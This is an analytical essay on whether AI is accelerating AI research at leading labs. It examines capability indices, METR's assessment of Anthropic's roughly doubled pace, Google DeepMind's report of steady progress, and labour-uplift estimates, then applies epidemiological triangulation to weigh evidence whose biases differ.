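A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-term progress, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so that the easy ones distinguish between early models and the hard ones between the latest. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

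Indices of this kind use item response theory, a method from educational testing that Fithian also applied to time horizons. In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to be scored on every benchmark. If a model from 2023 and one from 2026 have no benchmark in common, models released in between can link them through overlapping benchmarks.

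Suppose *k* is 0.2. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points more capable scores 88%, one 20 points more capable scores 98%, and one 25 points more capable scores 99%. Near the top of a benchmark, five points of real progress therefore change the score by only about one percentage point, a change small enough for a few faulty questions to hide. This is a growing problem for the AECI, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

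The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so it is meaningless to call one model twice as capable as another. Analysts can compare rates of growth only if a point stands for the same amount of progress at every level, which depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so the curve amounts to an assumption about how their difficulty is spread. If a benchmark contains a few extremely hard questions, moving from 90% to 95% takes more progress than the curve implies. A different assumption stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which can change whether a trend looks straight or bent.

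### From a steeper line to an acceleration factor

To estimate an acceleration factor, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. The factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

Estimates of how much the industry's progress sped up in 2024 range from a factor of 1.4 to 2.3, depending on the index, date and models used. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September of that year. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, a factor of 2.3. Another Epoch AI analysis of the same index dated the change to April 2024 and found that growth became 90% faster, a factor of 1.9. METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024, a factor of 1.4.

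A single outstanding model can also make progress look faster than it is. If the model causes a one-time jump and progress then continues at the old pace, a straight line through the models before and after the jump will still be steeper than the old line. An analyst needs several models after the jump to distinguish it from a lasting increase in pace, and those take months to appear.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

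METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of a company's pace of progress so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed staff, examined data on compute and headcount, and reviewed internal benchmark scores and records of AI use. METR's own list of the evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results.

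METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's scores for them and dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which puts internal and public models on one timeline.

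Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The news agency AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks cover best.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
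|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously had in almost two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so this range is a better guide than the interval to what the AECI can establish.

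METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 once it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference matters because outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's own index whether a rise in scores is specific to its tests.

Internal models strengthened the case for a lasting change. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic system card had put the factor at about 1.7, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 with the newest internal models included. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. METR's graph shows growth of 29 points a year since October 2025, which is 1.9 times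 an earlier rate of about 15. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one would give about 25 points, and a single jump of 4 points would make up the rest of the year's gain. Both descriptions fit the past year, but the one with a jump forecasts slower growth for the next year, because the jump would not recur.

METR also guessed that most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in autonomous work, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The acceleration METR described therefore came mainly from people working with AI.

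### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose when something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

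The public evidence is enough to conclude that Anthropic's scores on tasks with clear answers have probably risen faster since about October 2025 than before. Epoch AI's ordinary index also shows the change, so this conclusion doesn't depend only on Anthropic's private version of the index. The evidence for a speedup close to a factor of 2 is weaker, because equally good analyses of the AECI give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 comes partly from evidence that readers cannot see.

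Readers have to take the 80% estimate almost entirely on trust, along with METR's finding, reported by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle either point. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Brinsa adds that METR's team was not unanimous about the pace, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

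There are still good reasons to give METR's judgement more weight than an outsider's guess. Its staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company, and they kept control of their methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just finding what they had looked for. However, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

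### Google DeepMind's report of steady progress

A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about itself. The safety report for its newest model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

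According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

That last figure depends on a narrow definition of autonomy. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that, as of September, AI had made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning they needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% therefore includes both changes that took three short instructions and changes whose central part an engineer rewrote by hand. If an engineer used to spend a day on a piece of code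 and now spends ten minutes giving an agent four instructions, the work is much faster but still falls within the 88.1%. So although the figure is good evidence that people remained involved, it does little to show that AI was not speeding them up.

The steady index is more relevant. Several differences from METR's assessment have to be considered before treating the two as contradictory.

| | METR on Anthropic | Google DeepMind on itself |
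|---|---|---|
| Who judged | An outside evaluator, with redactions by the company | The company |
| Index | AECI, with internal models | The company's own internal index |
| Question | How fast models improve on well-specified tasks | Whether AI research as a whole has accelerated |
| Finding | About twice the pace before October 2025 | Steady growth, no significant acceleration |
| Explanation | Perhaps 80% due to AI | An above-trend model credited to compute and organisation |

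The most important difference between the two indices is that they cover different companies. Anthropic may have accelerated while Google DeepMind did not, because it had stronger models to work with, used them differently or had more room to catch up. The indices also combine different benchmarks, so the same progress could appear as a bend in one and a straight line in the other. A modest acceleration would be hard to detect in either. METR's main interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and with similar noise Google DeepMind could easily have missed an acceleration by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3, though it probably would have noticed a sustained doubling.

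The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less reserved soon afterwards. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

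Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. If new discoveries get harder to find, a company may need increasing help from AI to keep the same pace. The situation could also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The News International also links self-improvement to faster releases, but a company that releases models more often may be publishing smaller improvements. Because the interview included no measure of the pace, it does not overturn Google DeepMind's October finding, but it is a reason to ask the company for newer data.

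### What else can steepen the curve

An index can show that progress has sped up, but compute, hiring and new training methods can all cause the same acceleration as AI assistance. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argued that much of the acceleration comes from research compute, which is used for experiments and which METR's conclusion doesn't cover.

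Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Both accounts could be accurate for different teams. METR had headcount data, which should have helped it separate the effects of hiring and AI, but readers can't see how it did so.

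Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly during the baseline period before late 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The factor would still be accurate, since it is a ratio of two rates, but it would support very different conclusions about AI.

The most serious alternative explanation is a change in training methods. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it after METR's assessment appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that began that year. The best ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began rising roughly twice as fast. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, one might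 expect a company to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but each of these companies sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

METR's account already allows for part of this, since it attributes much of the late-2025 acceleration to factors other than AI. But the AECI has risen along a fairly straight line since October 2025. If the early acceleration came mostly from other factors and the current one comes mostly from AI, as METR's account implies, then the first effect must have coincidentally faded about as fast as the second grew. That could happen, because the easiest gains from a new training method run out while AI tools keep improving. However, a new method can also sustain a faster pace on its own, as happened when the best ECI score rose faster for more than a year after September 2024.

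Google DeepMind's steady index gives the training-method explanation some support. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leading reasoning models by March 2025, so the company had probably already seen most of that change's effect. By 2026 AI was writing most of the company's code, and its rate of progress still did not change. This is only weak evidence about Anthropic, because the two companies used different models and indices.

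The causes should become easier to separate over time. If better training methods explain Anthropic's faster pace, the pace should level off at the new rate or fall as the gains run out. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless it is limited by compute for experiments or by discoveries getting harder. Other companies should also speed up when their own models become good enough, whatever training methods they already use. A forecaster who waits for this pattern will have a much better answer but will lose most of the lead time.

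### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She estimates a labour uplift of perhaps 10, starting from the assessment's main finding that the pace of progress has doubled.

Cotra treats capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, then squares both ends to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

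She then raises the figure because discoveries become harder. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by adding staff and compute every year. Those additions are not enough to sustain a faster pace, so the uplift has to keep growing.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose research input, meaning labour and compute combined, used to grow by 35% a year, just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. At 2.5 times the old pace, six months brings 1.25 years' worth of the old progress, which raises the input needed by a factor of 1.35^1.25, or 1.46. Ordinary growth over those six months raises input by a factor of only 1.16. AI has to make up the difference, so total input must be 2.5 × 1.46/1.16, or about 3.1, times what it would have been without AI. The labour uplift is the square of this multiple, so it must rise from 6.25 at the start to about 10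 after six months and about 15 after a year.

### Testing the assumptions

The result is very sensitive to the starting pace. The table uses Cotra's method, with algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, and leaves out the correction for harder discoveries. It assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, labour exponent 0.5 | Labour uplift, labour exponent 0.3 |
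|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | About 100 |

METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, and the uplift varies almost eightfold between those two values even if the exponent is fixed. With an exponent of 0.3, and algorithms supplying half of progress instead of two-thirds, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 39, close to the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic estimated in April. Anthropic and Cotra could therefore agree about the pace and still disagree by a factor of four about the uplift.

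The estimate of labour uplift also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If METR's guess of 80% is right and the pace has exactly doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Training compute contributes one-third of the old pace with or without AI, so AI has raised the contribution of algorithms from 0.87 to 1.67, a factor of 1.92. Before the correction for harder discoveries, squaring that factor gives a labour uplift of 3.7, compared with 6.25 if AI caused all of the acceleration.

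Cotra also assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend. In a model where labour and compute matter equally, each can fully make up for the other. If Anthropic now has twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicted, the labour uplift needed to double the pace falls from 6.25 to about 3.1. Hiring above the old trend would reduce AI's part of the uplift in the same way.

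Another assumption is that each point on the index corresponds to the same proportional gain in effective compute. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought questions a similar assumption in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, the same effort yields more points, and less help from AI would be enough to explain the same curve.

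Davidson also argues that a doubling driven by labour, before compute had become a bottleneck, rules out the view that compute strictly limits progress. This would count against low exponents such as 0.3, and so against the highest uplifts in the table. But the argument assumes that extra labour from AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute. In a revised version, Davidson makes his conclusions about AI's effect conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

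Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift, but this adds little support because it came from emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also can't show that AI has doubled the pace of progress. The public evidence is compatible with an uplift of 10. It is also compatible with an uplift between 2 and 4 if the true pace is nearer 1.4 times the earlier one, or if extra compute, new staff and better training methods account for part of the rise.

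## Triangulation: comparing sources whose biases differ

Public estimates of Anthropic's labour uplift range from about 2 to 10 or more. Averaging them would not help much, because most of the methods behind them are probably biased in the same direction. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study the causes of disease, since they often cannot run the trial that would settle a question. They use triangulation, which compares results from methods that have different biases.

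Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as strengthening conclusions about causes by "integrating results from several different approaches" whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. The word comes from surveying, where someone who cannot measure a distance directly can calculate it from other distances that are easier to measure.

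### The five criteria

Lawlor and colleagues set five minimum criteria for triangulation:

- Researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main sources of bias differ and are unrelated.
- All the approaches address the same causal question.
- The comparison allows for differences in how long, and at what stage of life, people experienced the supposed cause.
- Researchers state the main sources of bias in each approach.
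- Where possible, they also state which way each bias pushes the result. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions.

Unlike triangulation, replication repeats a study with the same design, and meta-analysis pools many similar studies into one average. Both reduce random error, but both rely on the studies being unbiased, so a flaw common to all of them remains. If fifty more AI companies surveyed their staff, the average would very precisely measure what staff believe about AI, but those beliefs could still be far from the truth.

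Applying several statistical methods to one dataset does not count as triangulation either. The methods make different assumptions, but they share the dataset's measurement errors and missing information, so they can all give the same wrong answer. In the reanalysis of METR's time horizons, for example, the doubling time hardly changed from one version to the next, but every version relied on METR's tasks and human completion times. Similarly, METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's capability index are a useful check on how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but they do not add a second source.

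Two different study designs can share a flaw. Researchers can estimate how cholesterol affects heart disease from a trial of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. They can also compare people who inherited different versions of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. But if this biological pathway also affects the heart other than through cholesterol, both estimates will be wrong for the same reason. Lawlor and colleagues advise against triangulating two such studies.

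### Blood sugar and birthweight

One of their examples is the effect of a mother's blood sugar during pregnancy on her baby's weight. An observational study measured blood sugar once, late in pregnancy, and adjusted for differences such as age and education. A genetic study compared mothers who had inherited variants that slightly raise or lower blood sugar, which is close to a natural experiment because parents pass on such variants at random. A trial randomly assigned 958 women with mild pregnancy diabetes to treatment or usual care. The table shows the effect of an extra 1 mmol/l of blood sugar. The weekly figures are the extra weight divided by the number of weeks of exposure.

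| Approach | Extra birthweight | Period of pregnancy covered | Extra weight per week | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational study | About 115 g | Last 13 weeks or so | About 9 g | Up, from differences between families |
| Genetic study | Over 300 g | All, about 40 weeks | Over 7.5 g | Slightly down |
| Randomised trial | Over 300 g | Last 11 weeks | Over 27 g | Up |

After adjustment for the length of exposure, the observational and genetic estimates are fairly close, and the trial's estimate is the exception. Without that adjustment, the trial and the genetic study seem to agree, and the observational study seems to be wrong. Lawlor and colleagues had expected the trial's estimate to be too high, because nobody had monitored blood sugar in the usual-care group. They had to assume that it stayed at its starting level, although it normally rises late in pregnancy. They therefore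 probably underestimated the difference in blood sugar between the groups, and so overestimated the effect of each unit of blood sugar.

They did not consider the question settled. The weekly figures depend on every week of pregnancy counting equally, and a single blood test is a poor measure of several months. They recommended studies that monitor blood sugar continuously for longer.

In another of their examples, lower blood pressure appeared to prevent the most heart disease in genetic studies, less in observational studies and least in trials. The likely biases could not explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and observational studies. But the trials followed people for an average of 4.6 years and the observational studies for 13.2, while the genetic variants had acted for a lifetime, on average 54.9 years. People benefited more the longer they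 had lower blood pressure, and once length of exposure was taken into account, the three results were broadly consistent.

### Breastfeeding in Britain and Brazil

Researchers can also use one method in two places where its main bias should differ. *What are the causal effects of breastfeeding on IQ* (Brion, Lawlor and colleagues, 2011) did this to test the claim that breastfeeding makes children slimmer and more intelligent. The claim is hard to test because of confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In Britain, well-off and educated parents are more likely to breastfeed, and their children differ from other children in many ways besides being breastfed.

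The researchers compared about 5,000 British children with about 1,000 from Pelotas, a city in Brazil. In Britain, the odds of breastfeeding at three months were 4.2 to 13 times as high at the top of the social scale as at the bottom, depending on the measure of social position. In Pelotas they were only 1.15 to 1.55 times as high. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) describes the confounding in Brazil as reversed, but these figures show that it was only weak. The link between wealth and weight did reverse, with children from richer families being thinner in Britain and heavier in Pelotas.

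| Study | Change in body mass index | Change in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, per step up in duration of breastfeeding | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.09) | +0.97 (0.62 to 1.32) |
| Pelotas, per step up in duration of breastfeeding | +0.14 (−0.07 to +0.36) | +1.97 (0.88 to 3.05) |
| Trial in Belarus, effect of promoting breastfeeding | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.3) | +5.9 (−1.0 to +12.8) |

Breastfed children were thinner in Britain but not in Pelotas, so social differences probably explain the British result. Breastfed children had higher IQs in both places. In Britain, those breastfed for at least six months scored 8.4 points higher than those breastfed for less than one month, but adjusting for social position cut the gap to 2.9. In Pelotas, the same adjustment reduced it only from 6.7 to 5.7. The Belarus trial was too imprecise to establish an effect on IQ by itself, but its estimate was in the same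 direction.

Lawlor and colleagues added a negative control, a test on an outcome that the supposed cause cannot plausibly affect. In their study, breastfed children were less likely to have had pigeons get into the family home, and this link was as strong as the one between breastfeeding and obesity. Breastfeeding does not keep pigeons out, so confounding alone can evidently produce a link of that size.

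### Opposite biases and shared biases

If two methods have opposite biases, the true value lies between their estimates. Suppose the true value is *T*, one method overestimates it as *T* + *a*, and the other underestimates it as *T* − *b*, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative. The estimates differ by *a* + *b*, so neither error can be larger than that difference. For example, if the estimates are 1.6 and 1.4, neither can be off by more than 0.2.

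The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* gives an example from a study of pesticides and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The study compared lymphoma patients with healthy people and with patients who had other cancers. Healthy people may forget past contact with pesticides more readily than patients do, which would make pesticides look too dangerous in the first comparison. The second comparison would make pesticides look too safe if they also caused some of the other cancers. The two comparisons gave similar results, so probably neither bias was large.

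If both methods err upwards, they give *T* + *a* and *T* + *c*, so they show only that the truth is no higher than the lower estimate. The gap between them is the difference between *a* and *c*, which can be zero however large the biases are. For example, two surveys could both report an uplift of 4 when the truth is 1.5. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) treats oppositely biased studies as upper and lower bounds, and warns that studies biased the same way may add no confidence.

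These statements leave out sampling error. An estimate from a small sample can fall on the wrong side of the truth by chance, so analysts have to widen the range between the two estimates. In Brion and colleagues' study, for instance, the Pelotas sample was too small to show whether the link with blood pressure differed from the one in Britain. A pooled analysis of more than 10,000 people in five low- and middle-income countries showed that the link did differ.

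A result that goes against its source's bias is especially informative. In the Belarus trial, mothers who breastfed because of the programme might also have adopted other healthy habits, which would have made breastfeeding look protective against obesity. The trial found no protection, which this bias cannot explain.

### Comparing the five kinds of evidence

To use the method on AI, forecasters have to agree on one question. The one used in the table is how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company. The directions of bias in the table are judgements about the most likely net error, and they would be different for another question.

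| Evidence | Quantity measured | Period | Population | Main bias | Direction | Bias it may share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of autonomous work | Length of tasks that AI completes alone | March 2025 to November 2026 | Leading models, compared with paid professionals | Tasks are cleaner than real work | Up | Training aimed at tests, as with capability indices |
| Randomised trials | Time per task | February 2025 to early 2026 | Mainly open-source developers | People withhold tasks they want AI for | Down | Tasks fixed in advance, as in benchmarks |
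| Self-reports | Speed or value compared with imagined work without AI | August 2025 to November 2026 | Anthropic staff and other technical workers | People misjudge how the work would have gone without AI | Up | Work that nobody would do by hand, as with code output |
| Adoption and code output | Use of AI and lines of code merged | 2024 to mid-2026 | Mainly programmers and Anthropic's engineers | Much of the extra code has little value | Up | Work that nobody would do by hand, as with self-reports |
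| Capability indices | How fast models improve | March 2024 to October 2026 | Models from Anthropic and other companies | Compute, hiring and new training methods also speed up progress | Up, as a measure of AI's effect | Training aimed at tests, as with benchmarks |

Only the randomised trials are likely to underestimate the effect, so a lower bound depends almost entirely on them. They are also the oldest evidence and the furthest from AI companies. The other four kinds of evidence could all point to a large effect, but each would add little to the others.

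Self-reports and code output have particularly similar biases. If an engineer has AI build a tool that nobody needed, the tool increases both the time savings reported in the survey and the lines of code counted, so a forecaster who treats the two measures as separate confirmations counts it twice.

Sources may also share a bias when one company controls the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Even when each source is honest, the same company decides what to collect and publish. The direction of this bias can vary with the company's purpose.

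### Mid-2025

METR's benchmarks measure AI working autonomously, while its first trial measured people working with AI, so their results do not actually conflict. Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, which reported a 50% productivity gain, does not directly contradict the trial either, because its respondents were different people doing different work and its questions were about productivity in general.

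The trial's recorded times still conflict with its participants' impressions, because both cover the same people, tasks and months and use the same measure. The recorded times are more reliable.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended projects, which biased the selection of tasks in the trial. So some withholding was already happening in early 2025, before METR reported it as a serious problem in the follow-up. But it cannot explain why the developers were wrong about the tasks they did submit.

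Because the developers withheld some tasks from the trial, its speed uplift of 0.84 is probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up all of their work. Their own estimate that AI cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because it covered only the work in the trial, and AI may have helped much more with the tasks they withheld.

Sources can also agree and all be wrong, as happened in mid-2025. The developers' forecasts, their estimates afterwards, and the forecasts of economists and machine-learning experts all pointed to a substantial speed-up, but the work actually took longer. A forecaster could have counted these as four sources, although two came from the same 16 people. All four were judgements, probably shaped by similar demonstrations and benchmark scores, so their agreement was weak evidence.

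Together, the trial and METR's other tests are good evidence that AI often failed to produce work that met the standards of real projects. In the trial, developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions, and in the other tests, agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. The agreement between these results deserves more weight because one method tends to overstate AI's usefulness and the other tends to understate it.

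People have since used the trial to correct other sources. In *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter rejected the twofold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported for Opus 4.5, arguing that the trial showed people overestimate such effects. METR also cited its earlier research when it questioned Anthropic's February 2026 survey. This is reasonable, but a survey figure that someone has lowered because of the trial cannot count as independent support for the trial, since both rest on the same 16 developers.

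### Autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the figures were even further apart. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold uplift, its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, and METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had about doubled. METR's most recent trial with a group working without AI had found time savings of only 4% and 18%.

Much of this spread disappears once the estimates are matched by quantity, date and type of work. Lines of code, labour uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities. The trial's results appeared in February, before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, and the twelvefold figure referred to internal models from November. The poor papers that agents wrote in the two case studies don't contradict a doubled pace, because those agents worked alone on open questions, whereas METR's estimate concerned progress on well-specified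 tasks at a company with many human staff.

A mismatch between populations can be harder to notice. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue does, even if neither company's own growth rate changes. For example, if one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, total revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

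Revenue measures demand for AI, so it is weak evidence about research. But like revenue, the best score on an industry-wide capability index can appear to accelerate when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead, even if no company's own progress has sped up.

METR's estimate for Anthropic and Google DeepMind's report on itself still conflict after their dates are matched. Both rely on a capability index and cover much of 2026. Heavy AI use and faster gains from reinforcement learning may have coincided at Anthropic but probably came at different times at Google DeepMind, so forecasters can compare the two companies as Brion and colleagues compared Britain and Brazil.

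By the same reasoning as in the breastfeeding study, Google DeepMind's steady progress suggests that something other than AI's help explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. But this reasoning requires AI to have about the same effect at both companies. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, considers this requirement arguably the method's biggest challenge. When two populations give different results, researchers often can't tell whether one result is biased or the effect really differs. Two companies are too few to tell which is true here.

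OpenAI's history provides a rough negative control. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI's models. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused most of that acceleration, because in early 2025 AI tools were still slowing down the experienced programmers METR studied, although OpenAI's staff may have had better tools. An index's growth rate can therefore double for other reasons, so the doubling at Anthropic is not enough to identify AI as the cause. METR did have other evidence that AI was the main cause, but most of it is not public.

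The size of the labour uplift is also still disputed. Kwa inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the code that Anthropic merged in the second quarter, and Cotra inferred about 10 from the pace of progress in autumn. Better models in the intervening months may explain some of the difference. Both estimates are probably too high, Kwa's because some of the extra code has little value and Cotra's because Cotra attributed the whole acceleration to AI. If so, the lower figure is the better upper bound for the second quarter. It is only a rough bound, because Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up only coding, which lowers his estimate.

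No trial with a control group working without AI gives a lower bound on the speed uplift for Anthropic's staff. The nearest substitute is METR's follow-up trial, which found uplifts of 1.04 for new participants and 1.22 for returning ones. In METR's survey a few months later, technical workers reported a median of 3. If both groups were typical of technical workers, the true uplift in early 2026 was probably between the trial's figures and the survey's, a range too wide to be much use for a forecast.

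The evidence is much better on whether AI had become more helpful since 2025. Self-reports and code output both rose, though both tend to overstate AI's help. The trials tend to understate it, and in them the ten developers who returned went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. That change is uncertain because so few developers returned. However, the trials' downward bias also seems to have grown, because more developers refused to take part or withheld tasks, so the true improvement was probably larger than the measured one.

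Sources with different biases also agreed that AI could not yet run AI research by itself. Benchmarks usually overstate AI's abilities, yet models failed METR's tests of research judgement. Anthropic's staff tend to report large gains, yet those METR interviewed did not say AI had made highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training. Google DeepMind reported that people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. It has an incentive to play down automation in a safety report, but that cannot explain the other two results.

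### Writing down the predictions first

Anyone who triangulates this evidence today knows the results beforehand, and can choose sources or assign biases to suit a preferred conclusion. *Causal inference with observational data* (Hammerton and Munafò, 2021) therefore argues that researchers should plan triangulation in advance instead of selecting supportive sources afterwards.

Treur and colleagues turn triangulation into a seven-step procedure. Researchers state the causal question, draw a diagram of the assumed causes, list the available data and choose methods whose biases differ. They then write out the exact question each method answers and how each bias would affect the result. Finally, they record the results they would expect if the effect is real and if it is not. Treur and colleagues recommend registering all this publicly before analysis begins.

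They cite a study of whether longer education improves wellbeing later in life. The study used four methods, including a comparison of siblings and a change in the school leaving age. The researchers stated beforehand that one method had too little data to give a statistically significant result, so they would check only whether its result pointed the same way as the others. They also committed to concluding that there was substantial bias if the results were not significant and consistent. These commitments made it harder to explain away an awkward result later.

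Forecasters could do the same for Anthropic's acceleration in 2027. The table sets out what three explanations would predict.

| Evidence to collect | AI's help is the main cause | New training methods are the main cause | Scores are rising faster than real ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | Growth keeps speeding up, unless compute or harder discoveries limit it | Growth settles at the new rate or slows | Growth continues on familiar tests |
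| Other companies' indices | They speed up once they have similarly capable models for research | They speed up when they adopt the methods | They speed up when they train more for the tests |
| Research teams that randomly get a new model first | They achieve clearly more than teams that wait | Little difference | Less difference than the scores suggest |
| New tasks that no developer has seen | Scores rise about as fast as on familiar tests | Scores rise about as fast as on familiar tests | Scores rise more slowly |

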